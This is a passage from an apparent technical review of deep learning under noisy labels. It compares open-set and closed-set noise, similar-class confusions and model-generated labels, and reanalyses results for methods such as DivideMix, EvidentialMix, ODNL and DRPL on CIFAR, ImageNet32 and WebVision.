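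Islam and colleagues reused the rater labels that Gu's team had released for CIFAR-10. Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 1.2 to 3.2 points at the three noise levels, but DivideMix did worse than ordinary training at all of them. At the lowest level, DivideMix reached 69.2%, compared with 84.4% for ordinary training. DivideMix usually does far better than that on CIFAR-10, so poor tuning may be part of the reason.

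Islam and colleagues also made their own noise by having models label deliberately degraded pictures, and this noise was harder for both co-teaching and DivideMix. When they added strong pixel noise, the models called so many pictures "frog" that only 24% of the pictures with that label were frogs. About 49% of all labels were wrong. Networks trained on the undegraded pictures with these labels scored 60.6% with ordinary training, 44.9% with co-teaching and 45.8% with DivideMix. Co-teaching had scored 65.8% on the rater labels, which had nearly the same noise rate. They attribute the failure to wrong labels that a network learns as easily as correct ones. Across these experiments, co-teaching's effect on model-made labels ranges from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 16 or more. Islam and colleagues did not test uniform noise.

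### Using knowledge of the labelling model

Methods that use information beyond the noisy labels have achieved larger gains on semantic noise. Gu and colleagues propose a Label Quality Model, which predicts an image's true label from its noisy label, an image classifier's output and facts about the rater, such as the rater's accuracy and the classes it often confuses. The model trains on the 10% of images that have both a noisy and a true label. The main network then learns from a blend of the predicted and given labels.

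On CIFAR-10 at 48% noise, the method reached 73.4% accuracy, up from 62.4% for an ordinary network with the same clean labels. Combining it with MentorMix gave 78.4%. On the other tasks, the gains at the highest noise levels were only four to five points.

Ye and colleagues' method for text, SiDyP, uses a pretrained model's representations to find each sentence's nearest neighbours. It takes candidates for the sentence's true label from the neighbours' labels and trains a second model to choose among them. On labels that language models produced without worked examples, SiDyP improved a fine-tuned BERT classifier by 7.2% on average and beat five earlier noise-handling methods in every experiment.

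*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) addresses the task of finding names in text, and adjusts the loss separately for each type of error the labelling model makes. On four datasets, each with three sets of model-made labels, this raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The method worked best when the adjustment matched the particular labelling model's errors, and no single error pattern fitted all the models. Identifying a model's pattern requires a small set of clean labels.

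## Is open-set noise as harmful as mislabelling among known classes?

Open-set noise usually does less harm than the same amount of uniform noise to a network trained without any correction. It does more harm when the training method repairs labels, because an open-set image has no correct label among the known classes. The damage also depends on whether the open-set images replace good training images or are added to them, and papers that seem to contradict each other often differ on this point.

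### What an outside image does to a classifier

Suppose a training set contains photographs of house numbers labelled "cat" or "ship". Every photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat", so for every input from a known class, the noisy-label probabilities equal the true ones. The relative signal strength for these inputs is 1, whatever the noise rate. An ideal learner would classify all the cats correctly and give some arbitrary answer for house numbers, which never appear in a test on the known classes.

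The ideal learner loses data if images of house numbers replace good images. Replacing 60% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 20,000 good ones. The part of Zhu and colleagues' error bound that shrinks with more data then grows by a factor of about 1.6, compared with a factor of 3 under 60% uniform noise.

In *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025) gave the transition matrix a row for each outside class and compared two inputs with the same total chance of a wrong label, one more prone to open-set noise and the other to closed-set noise. They proved that if each input has one nearly certain true class, the input with more open-set noise adds less classification error. This holds both for a network that learns the noisy-label probabilities exactly and for one that memorises every label. But the proof changes the noise at a single input and holds everything else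 fixed, so it does not cover how fitting an outside image changes the network's predictions on other inputs.

Open-set noise can harm a real network in several ways that the theorem leaves out. The network may use part of its capacity to memorise house numbers as cats. Because all inputs pass through the same layers, fitting the outside images may also distort the features it uses for real cats. If an outside image resembles a known class, as a leopard labelled "truck" resembles a cat, it can lead the network to classify similar cats as trucks. A noise-handling method may also do damage by "correcting" the label of an outside image, since no known class is correct for it.

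### Corrections that stop working

Wang and colleagues studied this last problem by training a small network, with six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. Besides the loss corrections and bootstrapping, they tested CNN-CRF, which infers the clean labels with a probabilistic model of how true and noisy labels relate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The same network reached 84.9% on clean data.

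| Method | Uniform noise | Outside images from CIFAR-100 | From ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.4 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| Backward correction | 75.2 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Forward correction | 77.8 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 69.5 | 62.1 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| CNN-CRF | 78.7 | 64.6 | 67.5 | 56.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 78.2 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

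Under uniform noise, every correction method improves on cross-entropy, by 7 to 16 points. When the noise consists of house-number images, forward correction, bootstrapping and CNN-CRF gain at most half a point, and backward correction loses more than four. Wang and colleagues argue that the corrections do worse here because a photograph of a house number remains noise whichever CIFAR-10 label it receives.

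Forward correction probably does almost nothing here for the same reason that it fails on semantic noise. It estimates its transition matrix from clear pictures, which have correct labels, so the matrix should be close to the identity. Backward correction uses the same matrix, yet it loses 4 to 7 points on all six of the paper's open-set datasets. One possible reason is numerical trouble from inverting the matrix, which Patrini and colleagues suspected in their own experiments.

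More surprisingly, ordinary cross-entropy training did no better with outside images than with uniform noise, and with house numbers it did six points worse. That goes against the argument above and against Lee and colleagues' results, in which 60% open-set noise reduced a DenseNet's accuracy far less than 60% uniform noise did.

### Pushing outliers away

Wang and colleagues' own method keeps the suspected outliers in training but uses them differently. After two ordinary epochs, it repeats these steps:

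1. Every ten epochs, compute an outlier score for each example from the network's hidden features. The score, called the local outlier factor, divides the average density of points around the example's nearest neighbours by the density around the example itself. A cat among cats scores about 1, and a house number that lies apart from the cats scores higher.
2. Add up each example's scores over all rounds so far and convert the total to a probability p of being an outlier. Examples with p above 0.5 count as noisy.
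3. Train on pairs of examples with a contrastive loss. If D is the distance between the features of two examples, the loss is ½D² for two clean examples of the same class, which pulls them together. For two examples of different classes, or one clean and one noisy, it is ½ · max(0, α − D), which pushes them apart until their distance reaches the margin α.
4. At the same time, train the classifier with cross-entropy, giving each noisy example the weight 1 − p and each clean one the weight 1.

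Two noisy examples never form a pair, because they may or may not show the same kind of thing. Examples that the detector flags as noisy keep some weight in step 4 because some are correctly labelled pictures near the boundary between classes, which are useful for training.

With 40% of the images replaced with CIFAR-100 images, the full method scored 79.3%. Running the outlier detection only once lowered the score to 70.3%, and removing it lowered the score to 63.5%, about the level of ordinary training. Without the contrastive loss, the method scored 68.4% when it deleted the suspected outliers and 73.1% when it assigned them to an extra "unknown" class. Using the suspected outliers as examples to push away from therefore worked better than deleting them, although these comparisons change two things at once.

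Wang and colleagues found that forward correction and CNN-CRF beat cross-entropy on some of the open-set datasets. They suggest that many CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images resemble CIFAR-10 classes, so some of this noise behaves like closed-set noise, which these methods can correct. They add that the two kinds are often hard to distinguish in practice.

Their numbers support this only in part. Forward correction gained 8.1 points over cross-entropy with ImageNet images but only 1.3 with CIFAR-100 images, not much more than the 0.3 it gained with house numbers. Its largest gain, 10.7 points, came with CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues had obscured with random pixel noise. Those images may have retained traces of their original classes, but they do not resemble another class the way a leopard resembles a cat.

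The method also worked on larger images. Wang and colleagues took 200 ImageNet classes and filled 20% of each with images from the other 800. A ResNet-50 scored 58.5% with cross-entropy, 64.2% with forward correction and 70.3% with their method.

### A benchmark with two dials

Image sets collected through web searches usually contain both closed-set and open-set errors. In *EvidentialMix*, Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark that mixes the two, with the total noise rate and the closed-set share set separately. With 60% noise and a closed-set share of 25%, for example, 15% of the images are CIFAR-10 pictures with shuffled labels, and 45% are outside pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels. The outside pictures replace CIFAR-10 images, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

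The benchmark shows a weakness in methods that relabel images. Sachdeva and colleagues plotted DivideMix's losses and found that they were practically indistinguishable for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and outside images. DivideMix therefore relabels both, and the new label is always wrong for the outside images.

EvidentialMix uses a loss that separates the two. Its sorting network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. If a_k is the evidence for class k plus 1, and S is the sum of these numbers over all classes, the predicted probability of class k is a_k/S. The loss is

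Σ_k [ (t_k − a_k/S)² + a_k(S − a_k)/(S²(S + 1)) ],

where t_k is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. The first part measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the second measures how uncertain the prediction is. With ten classes, three cases come out quite differently:

- The network has 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for anything else, and the label is "cat". The loss is 0.01.
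- The evidence is the same, but the label is "truck". The loss is 1.81.
- The network has no evidence for any class, as one would hope for a chair. The loss is 0.98, whatever the label.

Correct labels therefore tend to have a low loss, closed-set errors a high one, and outliers something in between. EvidentialMix fits a mixture of 20 bell curves to the losses and uses the curves' means to divide the training set into three groups. A second network trains on the clean and closed-set groups as in DivideMix, ignoring the open-set group for that epoch. It then relabels the whole dataset for the sorting network, which divides the examples again. The grouping depends on the sorting network having low confidence on outliers. If it confidently classifies a leopard as a cat, the leopard ends up with the closed-set errors or, if its label is "cat", with the clean images.

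The next table shows results at 60% noise, with CIFAR-100 as the source of outside images. Each cell gives peak accuracy, then final accuracy. Wang and colleagues had not released their code, so Sachdeva and colleagues implemented the method themselves.

| Method | All noise open-set | Half and half | All noise closed-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 88.2 / 82.1 | 84.1 / 66.3 | 83.1 / 59.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 83.4 / 78.0 | 80.5 / 55.2 | 77.1 / 45.6 |
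| DivideMix | 89.0 / 88.7 | 91.8 / 91.5 | 94.4 / 94.3 |
| EvidentialMix | 90.6 / 89.4 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 94.3 / 94.0 |

Closed-set noise harms RoG and the method of Wang and colleagues much more than open-set noise does, and the large gaps between their peak and final accuracy show that their networks memorised the wrong labels. DivideMix and EvidentialMix do better as the closed-set share of the noise rises, because they can then recover more of the wrongly labelled pictures.

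DivideMix's rank changes more sharply at 30% noise. Its peak accuracy is 94.3% when all the noise is closed-set, second to EvidentialMix. It falls to 89.3% when all the noise is open-set, the lowest of the four methods, behind Wang and colleagues' method (90.4%), RoG (91.4%) and EvidentialMix (92.9%). With ImageNet as the source of outside images, DivideMix loses less accuracy, and at 60% purely open-set noise it beats EvidentialMix, by 92.5% to 91.2%.

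### Outside images that help

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, questioned whether open-set noise always does harm. They kept all of CIFAR-10 and added randomly labelled images from a collection of 300,000 photographs that excluded every CIFAR class. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with closed-set noise, adding randomly labelled artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10 instead. Each training step in both experiments used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 added ones.

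With clean CIFAR-10 labels, adding a small number of outside images lowered accuracy, but the harm faded as more were added. With uniform noise in 40% of the labels, adding enough outside images raised accuracy above that of ordinary training. Adding closed-set noise lowered accuracy in both experiments, and on clean data it also made results vary widely between runs.

Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's limited capacity. The more examples a network has to memorise, the longer memorising takes, so a large set of outside images delays when it fits the wrong CIFAR-10 labels. Consistent with this, they found that late in training, the loss on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images was higher when the outside set was larger, which means the network had memorised fewer of them.

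The fixed batch size probably also explains why small outside sets do harm. Over 200 epochs, the network sees about ten million outside images, counting repeats. If the set has 10,000 images, each one appears about a thousand times, so the network can easily memorise its label, but with 300,000 images each appears only about 33 times.

This suggested a method that does not need a huge collection. Open-set regularisation with dynamic noisy labels (ODNL) draws a new random label for each outside image in every epoch. The network minimises

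loss on the training set + η · loss on the outside images with their current random labels,

where η sets the weight of the second part. There is nothing to memorise, because the labels keep changing. The best a network can do on an outside image is to give all ten classes equal probability, at an average loss of log 10, or about 2.3. With changing labels, 50,000 outside images worked about as well as the full collection.

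Wei and colleagues tested ODNL with a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10. These are the average accuracies over the last five epochs, in five runs:

| Noise in CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | With ODNL | Co-teaching | Co-teaching with ODNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Uniform, 50% | 69.5 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| Class-conditional, 40% | 78.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
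| Instance-dependent, 40% | 68.4 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Open-set, 40% | 88.5 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 91.9 |

ODNL raised accuracy for every kind of noise and for all six training methods the paper combined it with. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller, at 4 to 10 points over ordinary training and often about one point over co-teaching.

Outlier exposure, an older technique, also trains on outside images, but its target for each is a probability of 1/K for every class. ODNL's loss, averaged over its random labels, is exactly the same as outlier exposure's. Yet with 40% uniform noise, ordinary training scored 77.9%, outlier exposure 78.1% and ODNL 86.3%. The benefit must therefore come from the changing labels and not from the average push towards unsure predictions. According to Wei and colleagues, the random labels move the network's weights in random directions, which keeps it out of solutions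 where a small change in the weights would raise the loss sharply. Random movements caused by added CIFAR-like images would conflict with what the network learns from the correctly labelled ones and do harm.

The content of the outside images seems to matter little. In one comparison with 40% uniform label noise, ODNL scored 82.0% with real photographs and 80.2% with images of pure random noise. Subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-100 images gave about 81.6% regardless of how many classes they came from. ODNL also made the network better at recognising outside images at test time. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network mistook 92% of outside images for CIFAR-10 images, while the ODNL network mistook 13%.

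### Replacing images and adding them

Wang and colleagues found open-set noise harmful, and Wei and colleagues found it harmless or useful. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, leaving 30,000, while Wei and colleagues only added outside images. Adding images keeps all 50,000 clean ones, even if 300,000 outside images then make up 86% of the training set. The dispute over whether networks withstand massive uniform noise arose from the same difference between replacing clean examples and adding noisy ones.

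Wei and colleagues also ran the replacement experiment, using the same recipe as Wang and colleagues, with 40% of the images replaced by images from CIFAR-100 (last row of the table above). Ordinary training scored 88.5%, so replacement reduced accuracy, though by less than 20% uniform noise did. Most noise-handling methods did not help. Forward correction scored 85.5% and decoupling 84.7%, both below ordinary training, and only co-teaching improved on it by more than half a point. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that corrections designed for closed-set noise fail on outside images.

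ODNL raised accuracy from 88.5% to 91.5% without restoring any of the lost images. So some of the harm from replacement must come from something other than lost data, most likely from the network memorising the fixed labels of the outside images.

The two papers disagree about how much the noise harms ordinary training. On the same recipe, Wang and colleagues' network scored 62.9% and Wei and colleagues' scored 88.5%. Wang and colleagues used a much smaller network and no data augmentation (randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the training images). Without augmentation, a network memorises single images more easily, and each lost image matters more. This probably accounts for much of the gap, and would also explain why open-set noise looked as bad as uniform noise in Wang and colleagues' experiment but not in later ones.

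*Forget or Fine-tune?* studies machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained network, and compares it with retraining from scratch on the remaining images. With CIFAR-100 images as open-set noise, the network trained on the noisy data scored 95.1% at noise rates of both 30% and 60%. Retraining without those images gave 93.8% at the 30% rate and 91.0% at the 60% rate. The paper concludes that the outside images still contribute to what the network learns, so discarding them can be a mistake.

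But the paper's description of its method says the outside images replace CIFAR-10 images, while its discussion of the results says they are added to a complete CIFAR-10. The noisy network's score is the same at both rates, which fits addition. The retraining scores fit replacement, because deleting added images would leave the complete clean dataset, and retraining on that should give about 95%. The noisy network may therefore have had 50,000 good images and the retrained one only 35,000 or 20,000, in which case the comparison doesn't measure the value of the outside images. It is also hard to explain why retraining scored only 75.6% with 30% closed-set and 30% open-set noise, when it should have had as many clean images as in the 60% open-set case, where it scored 91.0%.

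EvidentialMix, with a similar network, reached peak accuracies of 92.9% and 90.6% at the same two noise rates, each within a point of retraining on the good images alone. If the retraining scores do show the accuracy that 35,000 and 20,000 good images allow, lost data would explain nearly all the harm that remains once a method handles the outliers well.

### Telling useful outsiders from harmful ones

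Since 2023, researchers have tried to sort outside images by their effect. In *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes and used it to label images from the other two. It labelled nearly all the dogs "cat". On MNIST, most 7s were labelled "2", but the 3s were spread over several classes. When Wan and colleagues added the confidently labelled outside images to the training set, with the network's labels, accuracy on the known classes rose. They call this class expansion, because the class "cat" has widened to include dogs.

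Two features of the experiment make this result less surprising. The network assigned the labels, so similar pictures received the same label, unlike the random labels in the benchmarks above. The test also contained only known classes, so the network was not penalised for calling an unfamiliar animal, such as a dog, a cat. The same habit would hurt a system that has to recognise unfamiliar images.

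Their method, class expansion contrastive learning (CECL), builds on the finding:

1. Run an existing method for closed-set noise, which marks some examples as clean and gives each remaining one the label of the most similar known class.
2. Average the features of each class's clean examples to get a prototype.
3. If a remaining example lies close to the prototype of its new class, treat it as a member of that class, whether or not it truly is one.
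4. Treat the others as "delimiters", which belong to no class, and push the features of the known classes away from them.

Wan and colleagues tested CECL on CIFAR80N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes count as unknown. With 20% uniform label noise, CECL scored 77.2%, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier method, 60.4% for co-teaching and 29.4% for ordinary training. With 80% noise, its lead over the best earlier method shrank to 0.9 points.

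Removing parts of CECL showed what each contributed. Step 1 alone scored 70.5%. Adding contrastive learning that treated every suspect example as a member of its new class raised this to 72.9%. Accepting only the suspects near a prototype and ignoring the rest gave 75.9%, and using the rest as delimiters, as the full method does, gave 77.2%. So most of the benefit of sorting the suspects came from keeping dissimilar images out of the known classes. The smaller gain from the delimiters could be chance, because all of these figures come from a single random seed.

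This helps explain why class expansion can work even though DivideMix struggles on EvidentialMix's benchmark. Both methods give outside images the labels of known classes, but CECL does so only for images that already resemble the class, while DivideMix does so for every image with a high loss.

Other methods still discard all images from outside the known classes. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, trust examples whose labels agree closely with the network's prediction, as well as others whose labels the network is confident in. They then use margins to divide the rest into closed-set errors, which they relabel, and outliers, which they discard.

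All such methods depend on recognising the outliers, and those that resemble a known class are the hardest to recognise. Feng and colleagues call these outliers "hard" and the others "easy". They found that a common detector, which flags an image if the network spreads its prediction over many classes, works only for the easy ones. For the hard ones, they propose using vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, or features learned without labels.

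Open-set noise can be mild enough that one method creates it on purpose. *Regression* means predicting a number instead of a class, and *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) divides the range of possible numbers into fragments and trains on pairs of them, such as fragments 1 and 3. For this pair, an example from fragment 1 with a label in fragment 3 is closed-set noise, while an example from fragment 2 with a label in either is open-set noise. When each kind was injected into a clean dataset, closed-set noise raised the prediction error considerably more. Training on pairs turns many closed-set errors into open-set ones, which interfere less with learning.

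In most of these experiments, the outside images had random labels. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation because a real outside image often resembles the class it is labelled as, and they expect that results for such images may differ.

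## Does it matter more that the confused classes are similar, or that images come from outside them?

The similarity of the confused classes seems to affect the ranking of methods more than whether the images come from outside the known classes. The two factors interact in their effect on accuracy. Confusing similar classes does extra harm when the mislabelled images belong to the known classes, but almost no extra harm when they come from outside. Both conclusions rest mainly on *Towards robust learning with different label noise distributions* (Ortego, Arazo and colleagues, 2021), which varied the two factors separately. Most other experiments change both at once, for instance by comparing a labelling model's errors on known classes with outside images that carry random labels.

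### Four kinds of noise from one dataset

Ortego and colleagues treated 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known and used the other 900 as a source of outside images. They shrank the pictures to 32 or 64 pixels a side and call the two versions ImageNet32 and ImageNet64. Crossing the two factors gives four kinds of noise:

| | Uniform | Non-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | Any of the other 99 labels, with equal odds | Labels of classes that networks confuse with the true one |
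| Open-set | Images from any outside class, with any label | Images from outside classes that networks confuse with the known class |

They averaged the confusion matrices of four trained networks to decide which classes are similar. Each entry of a confusion matrix is how often a network predicts class j for images of class i. ImageNet has separate classes for tabbies and tiger cats, which networks often mix up, so non-uniform noise would relabel a tabby "tiger cat" far more often than "ship".

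This noise is semantic only at the level of classes, because trained networks determine which classes get mixed up but not which images get a wrong label. For closed-set images, this is class-conditional noise. Islam and colleagues measure instance dependence by how much the label probabilities vary between images of the same class, and class-conditional noise scores exactly zero on that measure. This makes it a milder test than a labelling model's mistakes, because the most probable label can still be the right one for every image.

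### Wrong labels with a low loss

Small-loss selection uses losses to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Ortego and colleagues found that the losses of the two groups separate well under uniform noise but overlap under non-uniform noise. Suppose a partly trained network gives a picture of a tabby a probability of 0.2 for "tiger cat" and 0.001 for "ship". The wrong label "ship" has a loss of 6.9 and is easy to spot. The wrong label "tiger cat" has a loss of 1.6, the same as a difficult but correctly labelled picture whose true class gets a probability of 0.2.

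They then tried to find the wrong labels from the loss, after training with and without mixup. This worked fairly well with 80% uniform noise but poorly with 50% non-uniform noise, for both closed-set and open-set images.

Some wrong labels escape detection because the network can fit them to something in the picture. Ortego and colleagues mapped which parts of an image a network relied on for its answer. One network fitted the wrong label "dock" to a picture of a bridge by ignoring part of the bridge.

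Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. Yi, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, point out that networks fit rare classes more slowly, so correctly labelled images in those classes also have a high loss. If hedgehogs are a rare class, loss therefore doesn't distinguish a porcupine mislabelled "hedgehog" from a real hedgehog.

### Relabelling first, judging afterwards

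The method that Ortego and colleagues propose, distribution robust pseudo-labelling (DRPL), still uses the loss, but computes it on a network that has not spent its whole training on the given labels:

1. Train a network for 40 epochs on the given labels, then for 60 more while continually replacing all labels with the network's own predictions.
2. Compute each image's loss against its original label, and fit the losses with a mixture of two beta distributions, one for clean and one for wrong labels.
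3. Keep the labels that are very unlikely to be wrong (a probability of at most 5% on ImageNet) and treat the other images as unlabelled.
4. Train a new network on both sets, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with its losses to get a better division.
5. Train the final network on the new division.

The relabelling in step 1 matters because a network trained on its own predictions is less likely to memorise the original wrong labels, so the loss on those labels stays high.

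The next table compares DRPL with two earlier detectors on ImageNet32 with closed-set noise. Each cell gives the true positive rate (the share a detector picks of the examples it should pick), then the false positive rate (the share it picks of the rest), in per cent. A detector that guesses at random has equal rates.

| Closed-set noise | Two-stage method | NLNL | DRPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 23 / 8 | 83 / 3 | 89 / 2 |
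| Uniform, 40% | 14 / 6 | 77 / 3 | 94 / 5 |
| Uniform, 60% | 15 / 7 | 34 / 0 | 92 / 5 |
| Uniform, 80% | 15 / 9 | not given | 83 / 5 |
| Non-uniform, 10% | 28 / 4 | 80 / 9 | 82 / 2 |
| Non-uniform, 30% | 14 / 7 | 75 / 26 | 90 / 4 |
| Non-uniform, 50% | 12 / 9 | 64 / 34 | 87 / 11 |

NLNL fails in different ways under uniform and non-uniform noise. With 60% uniform noise, it misses two thirds of the examples it should pick, but almost all the ones it picks are right. With 50% non-uniform noise, it finds more of them but also picks a third of the examples it should leave alone. The pattern is the same for open-set images, where NLNL's false positive rate is at most 3% under uniform noise and reaches 22% under non-uniform noise. DRPL does much better, although Ortego and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with high rates of non-uniform open-set noise. This noise comes from whichever of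 the 900 outside classes look most like the known ones.

### How the ranking changes

Ortego and colleagues compared DRPL with four other methods, using a small ResNet with 18 layers: forward correction, mixup, joint relabelling (which replaces labels with the network's predictions) and dynamic bootstrapping, an earlier method by the same team that uses each example's loss to decide how far to trust its label. These are the accuracies on ImageNet32, in per cent, with peak accuracy first and final accuracy second:

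| Noise | Forward | Joint relabelling | Mixup | Dynamic bootstrapping | DRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 / 71.4 | 69.3 / 69.1 | 74.8 / 74.8 | 66.2 / 65.4 | 73.0 / 72.6 |
| Closed-set, uniform, 40% | 52.1 / 42.5 | 63.0 / 62.6 | 62.0 / 48.4 | 67.6 / 63.0 | 73.5 / 73.3 |
| Closed-set, uniform, 80% | 31.2 / 11.0 | 41.5 / 41.2 | 38.9 / 12.3 | 45.3 / 44.6 | 61.8 / 61.3 |
| Closed-set, non-uniform, 50% | 43.4 / 33.9 | 63.6 / 63.2 | 52.0 / 37.6 | 52.2 / 51.6 | 68.2 / 67.6 |
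| Open-set, uniform, 40% | 56.3 / 53.6 | 64.0 / 63.9 | 64.7 / 56.8 | 66.0 / 65.3 | 71.4 / 70.6 |
| Open-set, uniform, 80% | 40.1 / 26.4 | 45.0 / 44.6 | 47.4 / 26.9 | 39.3 / 38.4 | 54.1 / 53.2 |
| Open-set, non-uniform, 50% | 55.1 / 54.0 | 62.8 / 62.5 | 60.6 / 56.4 | 60.6 / 60.2 | 67.3 / 67.3 |

DRPL leads in every row with label noise, and at all the other noise rates tested, on both image sizes. With clean labels, mixup beats it.

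The ranking of the other methods changes with the kind of noise. Dynamic bootstrapping's peak accuracy is 4.6 points higher than joint relabelling's under 40% uniform closed-set noise, but 11.4 points lower under 50% non-uniform closed-set noise. This fits the detection results, because dynamic bootstrapping relies on the loss to identify wrong labels. Joint relabelling does not, and its accuracy depends much less on the kind of noise.

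Where the images come from can also change which method does better. At 80% uniform noise, mixup reaches a lower peak accuracy than dynamic bootstrapping on closed-set images (38.9% against 45.3%) but a higher one on open-set images (47.4% against 39.3%). Mixup's advantage on open-set images depends on stopping training near its peak, because by the end of training its accuracy has fallen to 26.9%, while dynamic bootstrapping is still at 38.4%.

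### The four kinds at the same noise rate

The table above can't separate the effects of the two factors, because the noise rates differ. Ortego and colleagues ran uniform noise at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and non-uniform noise at 10%, 30% and 50%. Taking the midpoint of the uniform results at 40% and 60% gives a rough figure for 50%, which allows a comparison of peak accuracies on ImageNet32:

| Method | Closed-set, uniform | Closed-set, non-uniform | Open-set, uniform | Open-set, non-uniform |
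|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 48.2 | 43.4 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Joint relabelling | 60.3 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| Mixup | 57.9 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| Dynamic bootstrapping | 65.6 | 52.2 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| DRPL | 71.8 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
| Average | 60.7 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 61.3 |

On average, switching from uniform to non-uniform noise lowers accuracy by about five points for closed-set images and almost nothing for open-set ones. Which method comes second to DRPL also depends on whether the confused classes are similar. Dynamic bootstrapping is second in both uniform columns and joint relabelling in both non-uniform ones, though for open-set images the margins are only one or two points. The midpoints for ImageNet64 give the same runners-up, but on that dataset dynamic bootstrapping comes second at 30% non-uniform open-set noise.

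Ortego and colleagues conclude that non-uniform open-set noise lowers accuracy less than the other kinds for all methods. They explain that an outside image resembling a known class still teaches the network useful features, and that the network's prediction for such an image doesn't harm the known classes. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that outside images absorbed into a similar class can help. At matched noise rates, though, the conclusion holds only in part. Non-uniform open-set noise does 8 to 12 points less harm than non-uniform closed-set noise to forward correction, mixup and dynamic bootstrapping, but the two differ by less than a point for joint relabelling and DRPL. For most methods, non-uniform open-set noise does about as much harm as uniform open-set noise. It looks mild partly because Ortego and colleagues tested it at lower noise rates.

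Open-set noise does less harm than closed-set noise, and the difference is clearer at the end of training. Under 50% non-uniform noise, Mixup's accuracy falls 4 points from its peak when the noise is open-set and 14 points when it is closed-set. A network that memorises an animal from outside the known classes as a similar known one has probably learned little that conflicts with the correct labels.

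Memorisation also leaves much of the network intact. Ortego and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise 25 new classes, using features from each of the four blocks of layers in networks that had memorised the noise. Except at 80% uniform noise, only the last block's features had become worse.

### What perfect knowledge of the noise would be worth

They also gave two methods information that no user has. Forward correction received the true transition matrix, and a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled images together, was told exactly which labels were wrong. On ImageNet32 with closed-set noise:

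| Noise | Forward, estimated matrix | Forward, true matrix | DRPL | Wrong labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 80% | 31.2 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Non-uniform, 50% | 43.4 | 65.7 | 68.2 | 73.2 |

Giving forward correction the true matrix instead of an estimate adds 22 points under non-uniform noise but only 3.5 under uniform noise. Most of its failure under non-uniform noise therefore comes from estimating the matrix badly, which Patrini and colleagues also identified as their bottleneck. At 80% uniform noise with 100 classes, the relative signal strength is about 0.19, so a learner needs roughly 27 times as much data as with clean labels, and knowing the matrix doesn't make up for the missing data. DRPL scores five to seven points below what perfect detection would achieve.

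### The test on web images

Ortego and colleagues also trained on the first 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of photographs from web searches. These classes contain about 137,000 images, and by one estimate around 20% of the labels are wrong. DRPL flagged 17% of the images, mostly from outside the classes. *Addressing Out of Distribution Label Noise in Webly Labelled Data* (Albert, 2022) also reports far more outside images than closed-set errors, based on a hand check.

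| Method | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DRPL | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| Mixup | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| PENCIL | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Dynamic bootstrapping | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| DivideMix | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| Joint relabelling | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| Forward correction | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| DMI | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 73.9 | 73.8 |

PENCIL learns corrected labels while training the network, and DMI is a loss based on information theory. Mixup, which has no mechanism for finding wrong labels, beats all but one of the methods designed to handle them.

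The scores on WebVision are close together and hardly fall at the end of training, as with non-uniform open-set noise. Ortego and colleagues conclude that this kind of artificial noise best resembles real web noise. The resemblance is more in the size of the effects than in the ranking of methods. Joint relabelling is second under 50% non-uniform open-set noise but only sixth on WebVision.

### Settings chosen with clean labels

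Ortego and colleagues used small images, one network design and a single configuration of each method for every kind of noise. They argue that using a single configuration is fairer. DivideMix's published CIFAR scores came from settings chosen on clean data, separately for each noise type and level, so Ortego and colleagues declined to compare DRPL with those scores. On WebVision, which has only one kind and level of noise, they ran DivideMix's official code, and it scored four points below DRPL. In DivideMix's own WebVision set-up, which uses a different network, its published score of 77.3% is about the same as DRPL's 77.1%.

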